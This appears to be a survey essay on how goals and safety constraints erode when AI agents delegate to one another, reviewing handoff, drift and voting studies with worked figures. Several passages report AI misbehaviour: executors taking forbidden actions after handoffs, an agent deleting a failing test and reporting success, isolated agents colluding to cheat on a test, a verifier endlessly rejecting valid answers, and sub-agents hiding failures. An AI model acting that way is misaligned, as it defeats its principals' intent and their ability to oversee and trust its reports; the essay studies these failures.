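These percentages do not measure how often damage occurs in ordinary work. The experimenters gave the handoff writers contexts likely to weaken the blocker, such as an existing plan or repeated assurances, and simulated all the stages of repeated compression in a single model response. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and few possible actions. Most importantly, the experimenters told the baseline executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed despite caveats, so once a handoff had turned a requirement into a caveat,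 the executor had little reason to avoid the forbidden action. A deployed agent that can look up an approval itself should do better, and the authorization result suggests that it may need little prompting.

The rate of forbidden actions also varied widely between models. Across all experimental conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning did so in 58.3% of episodes. The finding that blockers lose their force in handoffs is better supported than any of these action rates. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which experimental condition had produced them. By majority vote, they found that the blocker had been deactivated in 90.4% of handoffs from damaging or partly repaired conditions, and in 1.6% of handoffs that should have kept it.

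### The part at the expense of the whole

An agent can follow its own assignment perfectly and still defeat the purpose of the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that already meet the goal, because it gives too much weight to its job of admitting only answers beyond doubt. A checker like this on the supplier team could keep the board from ever getting a report, even though each of its objections sounded reasonable. It might refuse the report because Cedar could change its price tomorrow, then refuse the next version because the register might be out of date.

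An orchestrator can also distort a goal by delegating a subtask that doesn't match the user's request. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that had to send each question to a searching sub-agent. The questions were about simple facts, such as the release years of books and the growth rates of countries. One was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked the sub-agent for the release year of a song with the same title. The sub-agent returned 2015, which was correct for the song but didn't answer the user's question about the novel.

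Orchestrators often added details like this, and the details were usually wrong for books newer than the model's training data. When GPT-5 delegated a question about a new book and specified the medium, it was right only 4% to 6% of the time, compared with 63% when it searched by itself. The single agent could recover more easily from a wrong assumption because it saw both the assumption and the search results that contradicted it.

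Sub-agents' failure to report problems to the orchestrator did further damage. In one case, the orchestrator asked for growth figures from the World Bank's website, which blocked the sub-agent's request. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If a researcher agent enters "valid" from an old copy of the certificate register, its orchestrator likewise doesn't know that it should stop or try another source.

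When a website refused access, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for orchestrators that had to delegate and 52% for those that could choose. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest the hidden errors as one possible cause. They then told sub-agents to report inaccessible pages. On the growth questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% when it had to delegate, still far below the single agent's 89%. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%, so reporting a failure helps only if the orchestrator can respond to it properly.

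### Authority that grows on the way

The sender has authority to send one email, with one version of the report, after one approval. In a later handoff, an agent might describe the sender as "the agent that writes to the board", and the next agent might ask it to answer the board's questions about Cedar. Each change looks small, but the manager never authorized the team to correspond with the board.

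Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this authority drift. It is one of five forms of what they call constraint drift, in which a safety constraint loses its practical force while a team of agents works. They illustrate each form with programming agents:

- In memory drift, an agent stores or recalls a constraint imprecisely. "Do not delete outside auth", where "auth" is a folder, becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
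- In authority drift, permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit the settings of a live system.
- In information-flow drift, sensitive content such as a password-like access key gets into a message between agents.
- In accountability drift, an agent deletes a file and leaves no evidence that anyone had authorised it.
- In utility-induced drift, an agent improves its apparent success by weakening a constraint, for example by deleting a failing test before reporting that all is well.

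Constraint drift differs from two better-known problems. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flaw in how people measure its success, and in goal misgeneralisation, training leaves a model with a goal that nobody intended. Constraint drift can happen even if the constraint was right at the start and every agent would have obeyed it. It also includes cases where the goal was not distorted. For example, a principal may well have wanted the file deleted, and only the proof is missing. Li and colleagues regard the five forms of constraint drift as overlapping and the list as open to additions.

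### Drift inside one agent, and its inheritance

An agent's goal can change without any handoff. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They measured it in a simulated stock market, where an agent had to either maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions, and each goal required different stocks. They scored drift through action as the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks that suited the agent's goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

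The agent then received emails and news articles that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. When the assigned goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding to the prompt that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift. A harder test resembled delegation more closely because the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary step before returning to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16.

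Agents in this test failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. The supplier team could fail in the same way if it follows the right rule from now on but leaves in place a recommendation that an agent wrote under the wrong rule.

To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction could not explain the effect. When they replaced the agent's own past outputs with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of behaviour in their context, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

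If an agent imitates its own earlier behaviour, it might also imitate another agent's. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, all except the older GPT-4o-mini held to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The team then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and gave its entire history to a newer model, which had to continue for another ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been stable on their own, began to drift as well. Some other models identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

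This complicates the case for giving the next agent more context. In the *Hallucination Cascade* chains, seeing earlier answers seems to have helped agents correct facts, but an agent that sees earlier actions may treat them as a guide to what it should do. The effect depends heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first in the queue, nearly every model recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. A general tendency to obey the developer's instructions over a user's did not protect a model from drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a direct test of this tendency and still inherited the drift.

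An aim can also spread among agents that have delegated nothing to each other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated. Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with METR, describes them in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* as helping one another cheat on a test.

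### Hard cases for the definition

Goal distortion is measured against what the principal wanted, not the text of the last handoff. The difference matters when an agent disobeys that text for a good reason.

Suppose Cedar's certificate is valid today but expires before the pumps arrive. The writer has instructions to recommend the cheapest supplier with a valid certificate, and Cedar technically qualifies. If the writer recommends Birch and explains why, it departs from its literal instructions but serves the manager's purpose, so it has not distorted the goal. A check that compared the report only with the handoff would wrongly flag the recommendation as a distortion.

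However, agents can be wrong about the purpose. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' book searches, the orchestrator added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, to a request about a book called *Sebring*, which helped the sub-agent find the right one. Adding "song" to the request about *The Night We Met* was the same kind of initiative, but it ruined the answer. Some conditions also leave no room for initiative. The sender might reason that legal review exists to catch mistakes, find none in the report and email it to the board without that review. But the manager wanted the legal department to make that judgement, so the sender has distorted the goal even if the report is flawless.

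An instruction can also be ambiguous from the start. "Cheapest" could mean the lowest price per pump or the lowest total cost including delivery. If the manager meant the total and the orchestrator assumes the price per pump, the distortion happens before any agent has delegated anything. If the manager never considered the difference, the orchestrator's choice is only a guess and doesn't misrepresent what the manager wanted. The guess becomes a distortion if the orchestrator presents it to the writer as the manager's decision, because the writer then has no reason to ask.

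Srivastava and colleagues show why it helps to keep these cases apart. Besides the 29 builds with lost attachment fields, they found 25 that returned their results in the wrong form. In 19 of these, the orchestrator never got the required fields from the customer, and in the other 6, the sub-agent had the requirements but still made a mistake. A better handoff would have fixed none of the 25, but asking the customer more questions might have fixed most of them. Even the best of the seven models, Claude Opus 5, drew out only 65% of the requirements that the simulated customers held, compared with 83% for human participants.

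An ambiguous prompt can also lead to behavior that looks like goal drift. Menon and colleagues found that when GPT-5-mini took over another agent's history, it strayed from its goal if the prompt did not explicitly state that the available budget included stocks already in the portfolio. When the prompt did state this, the model followed the goal consistently.

Finally, principals change their minds. An hour into the job, the manager might write that delivery time now matters more than price, which makes Birch the better choice. A writer still working from the old handoff will recommend Cedar. Nobody has altered its instructions, but they no longer match what the manager wants. The definition therefore has to refer to the principal's current wishes, and a handoff that drops an old priority because the principal withdrew it is faithful. Sun and colleagues propose testing agents on cases where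 the grounds for a condition still hold and on cases where new evidence or authorization justifies a revision. An agent that refused every change would fail the second set of cases.

Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to make cutting emissions the goal. No message announced the change, so the models had to detect it from the prompt itself. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude with reasoning usually switched.

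In a team, a new instruction has to reach every agent that still has the old one, and each agent has to decide whether the sender was entitled to give it. The manager in Voroshilov's experiment was presumably entitled to ask for a larger mailing, but asking for more names did not remove the consent requirement. An agent that took the six impatient messages to mean the requirement had been dropped would have acted on permission the manager never gave.

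## Does delegation amplify the distortion of goals?

A single handoff can drop a requirement or turn it into advice, and a large job involves many handoffs. Hammond and colleagues worried that goals would become more and more distorted as they pass down a chain of delegation. The argument behind that worry has six premises:

1. Each time an agent delegates, it restates the goal incompletely.
2. The sub-agent serves the restatement.
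3. The agent that delegated cannot fully check the result.
4. When a sub-agent delegates in turn, its restatement builds on the one it received.
5. One distorted instruction can reach many sub-agents.
6. A more capable sub-agent pursues a wrong goal more effectively.

If all six hold, a team should end up further from what its principal wanted than a single agent would, and the gap should widen as the team grows deeper, larger and more capable.

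Delegation could amplify distortion in two ways. Distortions could accumulate, so that ten handoffs do more damage than one, or each distortion could grow as it passes from agent to agent. The case for accumulation is fairly good, but the case for growth rests mostly on theorems about agents that optimise much harder than a sub-agent writing a two-page report.

### What a restatement leaves out

Economists have usually studied delegation as a conflict of interest, in which an employee serves the employer badly because the employee wants something else. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most present AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but delegating to them still causes losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) traces these losses to three gaps: the principal can't write down an objective completely, the agent uses information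 the principal never sees, and the principal sees the outcome but not the steps behind it. For example, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" may close them without solving the customers' problems.

Still, an orchestrator doesn't have to restate a goal. It can forward the request word for word, which *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) treats as a separate case from splitting, trimming or rephrasing the task. If the orchestrator had pasted the manager's 35-word request for the supplier report above every assignment, the researcher and the writer would also have known about the legal condition. Incomplete restatement is therefore something developers can change, but forwarding the request doesn't supply what the manager left out.

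A sub-agent that is a language model can fill some gaps in a restated goal sensibly, because it knows a good deal about what people who buy pumps usually want. It could guess that the pumps should be safe, though it could hardly guess that this particular board must see nothing before the legal department does. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a model cannot distinguish the objective its designers gave it from the task that this objective approximates. That is a fair description of a system trained to maximise a number, but it fits a language model reading a handoff less well.

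An orchestrator could pass on its entire working context, but that context may contain conclusions it has since abandoned. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested how inheriting these conclusions affects a sub-agent. In one task, the sub-agent had to identify the highest spending category, given groceries of $40 and $30 and dining of $50, $25 and $40. An outdated note listed groceries, which had been correct before the later dining entries, and a newer note listed dining. The sub-agent always received the expenses, which were enough to determine the answer. It received them alone, with the correct note, or with the correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated one.

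| Qwen3 model, by number of parameters | Accuracy with the evidence alone | Change after adding the correct note and 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 0 points |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | −19 points |
| 4 billion | 82% | +15 points |
| 8 billion | 85% | +13 points |
| 14 billion | 80% | +20 points |

Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model did clearly worse with the inherited notes, which explains the "danger band" in the paper's title. The smallest model wasn't robust either. The correct note raised its accuracy by about 30 points and the outdated copies lowered it by about as much, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The larger models seem to have compared the correct note with the outdated one. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the outdated one 94% of the time.

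All these models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so "mid-capability" doesn't describe the cheaper models that companies now use as sub-agents. The band also did not appear on two standard question-answering datasets, and Llama models resisted the stale notes above a threshold but had no safe region below it. The finding about handoffs is more useful. Averaged over the four smaller models, accuracy was 95% with the evidence and the correct note, 74% when the outdated copies were added, and 72% with the evidence alone. But the experimenters knew which note was outdated, whereas an orchestrator would have to work that out. They also tested conclusions about facts rather than goals. An old priority, such as "price matters most" after the manager has switched to delivery time, might linger in a copied context in the same way, but that is a guess.

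### What the delegating agent can check

If an orchestrator could check every result against the original goal, an incomplete restatement of that goal would only cause delay. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a proposal for securing chains of agents in federal agencies, argues that no deterministic procedure can judge without error whether a delegation in ordinary language preserves the intent of the delegation above it. It draws an analogy to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. *SentinelAgent* claims no formal proof, because a sentence is not a program. Even if the claim is right, it rules out only perfect checks, and an imperfect check can still catch most of the damage.

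Cost is a more practical limit. Darapaneni and colleagues write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β describes how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Suppose a review costs $10 and β is 1.5. The cheapest policy then leaves 78% of actions unreviewed if the expected harm is $3, but only 8% if it is $8. These numbers are illustrative because no one has measured the quantities in a real deployment, but they show why even a careful principal would accept some results without reading them.

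Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured what an orchestrator misses when it relies on a sub-agent's reading. The system answered questions about 180 invented facts, such as who designed a fictional compact, and each question had two possible answers. The experimenters planted forged records in the store of files that held the answers. Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could spot: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the accession line found on every genuine record. An error counted only if the system answered correctly without the forgery and wrongly with it.

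The orchestrator either searched the files itself or had to send a sub-agent to do it. In Claude Code, for example, Claude Opus 5 delegated to another Opus 5 or to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang and Mannby also tested Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and a simple harness of their own.

| System | Orchestrator reads the files | Equally strong sub-agent reads them | Weaker sub-agent reads them |
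|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forged expert annotation | 1/180 | 0/180 | 20/180 (11%) |
| Codex, forged expert annotation | 0/180 | 1/180 | 44/180 (24%) |
| Own harness, several false sources | 0/540 | 11/540 (2%) | 553/900 (61%) |

Delegation to an equally strong sub-agent added almost no error. In the two commercial products, delegation added no error when the files contained no forgery. Most of the error came from using a weaker reader. These results are evidence against the idea that every handoff of information is harmful in itself. But because the experiments introduced a false fact and left the goal unchanged, they test whether an orchestrator can check a sub-agent's work and provide little evidence about whether the orchestrator's instructions become distorted.

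A harder test in Claude Code, with five forged documents, suggests how the checking failed. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs and adopted the false claim once. When it delegated the reading to Haiku, Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 runs, and Opus adopted the claim 75 times. In 21 of those 75 cases the report had mentioned the problem, so Opus was also at fault. Opus made about half as many rounds of tool calls when it delegated (3.2 compared with 6.3), which is consistent with delegation removing the occasion for checking but doesn't prove it.

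The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. Haiku alone accepted the five-document forgery 136 times, so the stronger orchestrator did prevent many errors. When the experimenters removed both flaws from one type of forgery, Opus 5 was wrong 175 times alone and 173 times with a sub-agent. Delegation does the most harm when a less careful model does the reading in place of one that would have caught the error.

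Many of these failures were also avoidable, because the orchestrator could often have checked its sub-agents' work but didn't. In a simulated chain, five models that combined other agents' reports repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. With access to the source, they made no errors in 780 cases. In a smaller test with a real harness, a warning that the files might be unreliable reduced the errors from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

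### Losses along a chain

Long before AI agents, Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that firms don't grow without limit because intentions are gradually lost as they pass down through an organisation. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is a at every step, a firm with n levels loses a share 1 − a^(n−1) of the top manager's intentions. The fraction can also differ between steps, as in an example from *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). There, 90% of instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, which leaves 85.5%.

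Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat, although nobody had meant to draw one. Williamson likewise held that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives, so the theory also applies to agents with no interests of their own.

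Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same formula to AI agents. If each hop loses a share e of the principal's intent, the share lost after k hops is

1 − (1 − e)^k.

If the loss per hop is 3% (e = 0.03), the total loss is 14.1% after five hops and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is an assumption, and the model is presented as conceptual. It assumes that losses are equal at every hop, independent of one another and never repaired.

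The total loss depends heavily on whether agents drop the same details. If every agent dropped the same 3% of a full request, the loss would stay at 3% however long the chain became, but if each dropped a different 3%, it would reach 15% after five hops and 30% after ten. The model's figures are therefore close to the worst case. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost most of their details early and then hardly changed, which suggests that real losses overlap. Repair would also limit the loss, to 11.6% after five hops and 17.3% after ten if each hop restored a tenth of what was missing.

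The assumption that every part of the intent matters equally is harder to defend. "Only after the legal department has approved it" is a small part of the manager's request, but losing it does more harm than losing almost any other part. A chain could therefore preserve 97% of a request and still lose the most important part.

The formula also describes only how distortion accumulates. Each hop removes 3% of the remaining intent, so the tenth hop removes less than the first. For delegation to amplify distortion, one change would have to make the next more likely or worse. That can happen when an agent imitates the behaviour it inherits, as some models did in Menon and colleagues' experiments, but the formula doesn't account for it.

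Economists disputed Williamson's conclusion on similar grounds. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn recount, Marris and Mueller argued that good monitoring could reduce errors as they are passed along, and Calvo and Wellisz argued that a hierarchy need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the first objection because a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That holds only if each person sees just the previous copy. Software can easily give every sub-agent the manager's own request as well, so the first objection is probably stronger for AI agents than it was for firms.

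*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates from data that 6.1% of briefs go off-target, compared with the assumed 3%. He compared runs with different numbers of handoffs, using 1,012 runs of multi-agent systems labeled for whether agents misunderstood or ignored one another. At that rate, and leaving aside a system's other failures, 27% of runs with five briefs and 47% of runs with ten would contain at least one bad brief.

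The estimate is fragile. Only one system, Magentic, showed a clear increase in failures with the number of handoffs, and a run that goes wrong may produce extra handoffs. A narrower definition of failure gave an estimate of 2.3%. More importantly, the calculation counts runs with at least one bad brief, so it supports the claim that briefs often go wrong but doesn't test whether later briefs inherit the faults of earlier ones.

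Long chains also seem to be rare in practice. He examined 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions in which the agent used at least one tool. Only 563 (7.8%) created a sub-agent, and none of the sub-agents created another. For now, ten-hop delegation chains are mostly a concern about how people may use agents in the future.

### One instruction, many sub-agents

A distorted instruction does more damage if an orchestrator gives it to ten sub-agents instead of one, but this may not make delegation worse on average. Suppose the orchestrator has a 3% chance of distorting each instruction it writes. Whether it copies one instruction to ten sub-agents or writes a separate instruction for each, an average of 0.3 sub-agents receive a distorted version.

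The pattern of failure differs, though. There is a 3% chance that all ten sub-agents go wrong together with the shared instruction, and a 26.3% chance that at least one goes wrong with separate ones. Sharing is safer when a single mistake is enough to cause harm, for example if any of the ten could email the board. It is more dangerous when the orchestrator relies on disagreement to find mistakes, because ten agents with the same wrong instruction may all agree.

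More sub-agents can also be an advantage. *ALIGN* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a principal can get a better answer by recruiting more agents of comparable ability and choosing among their answers. The proof assumes that the principal judges every answer by its own true preferences and that the agents don't systematically undervalue what it values. The result therefore doesn't cover an orchestrator that has already misunderstood the manager, since it would choose the answer that best fits its misunderstanding.

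Here, too, current practice is modest. In the rounds where He's sessions created sub-agents, 74.5% created exactly one, and the average was 1.49.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the best-developed argument that competence can make an incomplete goal more harmful. In its model, a principal values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, an agent that keeps improving the attributes in its objective will eventually take resources from those the objective omits.

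The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Limited resources mean that the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each, while diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four values are 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to 14.1, even though revenue and engagement have risen from a combined 4 to 14.1.

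Under the general theorem, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the principal's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility form a compact set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Without compactness, the theorem no longer guarantees this result.

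A delegated subtask is a particularly risky objective because it is normally only a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small mistaken reward for the means can keep an agent from pursuing the end. Suppose that reaching the true goal earns 1,000 points but is followed by about 100 steps without reward, an average of roughly 10 points per step. If the objective mistakenly awards 50 points for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the best policy is to stay there forever, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the real one. In the supplier team, legal approval is such a stage. An agent judged only by how quickly it gets approval might remove every claim that a lawyer could question, and the board would receive an approved report with no useful information.

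These results depend on an agent that optimises for a long time. The writer in the supplier team recommends one of three companies and stops. In the content example, moderate optimisation helped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the principal can gain if the agent leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. Under further assumptions, the principal can gain by revising the objective often enough, provided the agent doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Delegation makes this harder because the orchestrator writes the sub-agents' objectives and the manager may see nothing until the work is done.

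Evidence from actual agents seems to show the opposite. Stronger sub-agents were much less likely to repeat a forged claim in Wang and Mannby's experiments, and the larger models in Hu and Ramachandran's tests resisted outdated notes when they also had a current one. These findings are compatible with the theory, because expected damage is the chance of a distortion multiplied by its severity. The experiments suggest that capability lowers the chance of some errors, while the theorems suggest that it raises the severity of a wrong goal. None of this work measures both in the same system, so it can't show which effect is larger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a line of research that would limit an agent's optimising power because of the danger from wrong goals, though this would also make the agent less useful.

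### Delegation games

Agents may also serve different people. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) considers several principals, each of whom delegates fully to one agent. The principals can fare badly because an agent doesn't do what its own principal wants (a failure of control) or because the agents work badly together (a failure of cooperation). For each kind of failure, the paper defines one measure of alignment and one of capability, all between 0 and 1.

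| Measure | What a value of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has exactly its principal's preferences. |
| Individual capability | The agent makes the best possible response to what the others do. |
| Collective alignment | All the agents have the same preferences. |
| Collective capability | The agents achieve the highest total welfare that their individual capabilities allow. |

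Sourbut and colleagues calculate individual alignment by putting the utility functions of principal and agent on a common scale, measuring the distance between them and subtracting half of it from 1. Opposite preferences therefore score 0. Individual capability is the share of the attainable gain that the agent achieves.

They illustrate the failures with two self-driving cars that choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to each car, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Each car loses 3 to congestion if both take the autobahn, and 2 if both take the beachfront road. Each does better on the autobahn whichever road the other takes, getting 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beachfront road and 3 instead of 2 if the other takes the autobahn. So both take the autobahn and get 3 each, which is a failure of cooperation because splitting up would give them an average of 4. If a passenger would rather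 see the sea and the car takes the autobahn anyway, that is a failure of control caused by misalignment. A car that miscalculates the best route has a capability problem.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best they could achieve:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R.

The sum over the n agents is the loss from misalignment, where IAᵢ is an agent's individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The difference w₀ − w_ε is the welfare the agents may lose through individual mistakes. The next term is the welfare they may lose by failing to cooperate, which shrinks as collective capability CC approaches 1. The factor r\* converts the agents' utilities to the principals' scale, and R corrects for differences in that conversion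 rate between agents.

A second bound limits the loss from conflicts that no amount of skill can remove. Each car would get 6 from having the autobahn to itself, but the best average the two can reach is 4. The gap between such an ideal and the best possible outcome is at most proportional to 1 minus collective alignment. Sourbut and colleagues also show that good control alone isn't enough, by constructing games in which every agent serves its principal perfectly and the outcome is still almost the worst possible.

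This supports one part of the argument about delegation, that a gap between an agent's aims and its principal's can leave the principal worse off. It doesn't show that the gap grows along a chain, since the model has one agent per principal and no agent delegates further. It also doesn't settle whether a wrong goal does more harm when the agent is more capable, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss.

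The measure of alignment does, however, limit how much misalignment can build up along a chain. It is based on a distance, and the direct distance between two points can't exceed the length of a route between them. If every agent in a chain has a utility function over the same outcomes, the misalignment between the manager and the last agent is at most the sum of the misalignments at each step, and it can be less because distortions can partly cancel. Five steps of 0.03 give at most 0.15, which matches the worst case in the chain of lost intent.

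### One agent with a long context

The obvious alternative to delegation is to have one agent do the whole job with everything in a single context. The agent can then still read the manager's original sentence about legal approval.

He compared the two arrangements by asking how many of the findings an agent or team collects will reach the final answer. With N findings and k levels of summarising, the expected number is

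Y = C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ).

C is the chance that a single search result makes it into the agent's next turn, which He measured as 0.57. The chance that a brief stays on target, μ, is 0.94. The exponent δ, about 0.34, describes how findings crowd each other out. For 100 findings, one agent would carry about 12 forward, a team with two levels about 6, and a team with three levels about 3. Each extra level loses nearly half of what remains, but crowding causes a heavy loss even with a single agent. The figures overstate both losses because they count search results the agent had no use for as lost.

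However, delegation also keeps mistakes out of the orchestrator's context. If each item in the context has a 2% chance of being wrong, an agent that reads 100 items has a 13% chance of reading no errors, while an orchestrator that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance. But this calculation assumes that a summary of ten items is no more likely to be wrong than a single item. Wang and Mannby's sub-agents often put the forged claim in their reports, and the orchestrators adopted it. He also concedes that one wrong fact in a long context rarely ruins a task.

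A single agent may not keep the original goal intact either. When its context fills up, the software compresses it. In a study by He, the median context shrank to 15.2% of its previous size. If the software compresses the manager's request too, the agent continues from a summary of it, much as a sub-agent continues from a handoff. Experiments by Arike and colleagues showed that single agents can also drift from a goal that is still in their context.

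On large enough tasks, a team is cheaper than a single agent, which has to keep rereading a growing context. For the same spending, He estimates that two levels of agents deliver more than one once a task involves about 403 findings. But the median session took in only 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex. Agents also didn't seem to delegate in response to the size of the job. They mostly delegated near the start of a session, and were slightly less likely to delegate as their contexts filled.

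The supplier report needs about nine findings, covering the price, delivery time and certificate status for each of three companies. Based on these figures, a single agent would do the job better, and there would be no handoff in which the legal condition could be lost.

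## When a team cancels errors and when it multiplies them

The supplier report needs three correct prices. Suppose each researcher agent misreads a price 10% of the time, independently of the others. If three researchers look up one supplier each, the report has a 27.1% chance of containing at least one wrong price. If all three look up Birch's price instead and the orchestrator takes the majority's answer, it accepts a wrong price at most 2.8% of the time. The agents have the same error rate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the orchestrator combines their work.

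### Joint failure and majority votes

If a result needs n parts and each part fails independently with probability p, the result fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 10%, that is 27.1% for three parts and 65.1% for ten. A majority of three fails only if at least two agents err, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

or 2.8%. This assumes the worst case, in which agents that misread Birch's price all misread it in the same way. If one reports $36, another $65 and the third the correct $63, no answer has a majority and the orchestrator knows that something is wrong.

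Majority voting increases the error rate if the agents are usually wrong. When three agents each err independently 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority answer is wrong 64.8% of the time.

The 2.8% also depends on the agents erring independently. Suppose that half the time the three agents are all right or all wrong together, perhaps because they rely on the same copy of the price list, and that they are wrong in 10% of those cases. The other half of the time, they err independently. The majority is then wrong 6.4% of the time (half of 10% plus half of 2.8%), and adding more agents barely helps.

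| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 5% |

When every part must be right, shared errors make a wrong report less likely. If the three researchers who look up different suppliers share a draw half the time, the chance of at least one wrong price falls from 27.1% to 18.6%, because the mistakes bunch together in fewer reports. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, points out that a chain does better than the product of its steps' accuracies if the errors cluster on the same hard cases, and worse if the handoffs add errors of their own.

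A team can use both arrangements at once. If three researchers look up each of the three prices and vote on it, the chance of a wrong price in the report is 8.2% when all errors are independent. The chance is 18.0% if the three researchers on each price share a draw half the time, so that they are all right or all wrong together. That is still lower than the 27.1% with one researcher per price, but it takes nine lookups instead of three.

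Adding a checker has a similar weakness. An error gets through only if one agent makes it and the checker misses it. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers the case where each of these happens with probability p and the two have correlation ρ. The chance that an error gets through is then

p²(1 − ρ) + ρp.

When p is 10%, the chance that both fail is 1% if their failures are unrelated, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1, in which case the checker catches nothing. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. Banu cites Knight and Leveson, who found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

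Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent votes a group of correlated votes is worth. For N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives an example in which eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that attempts with correlation ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ votes, or 3.3 in this example, however many the model makes.

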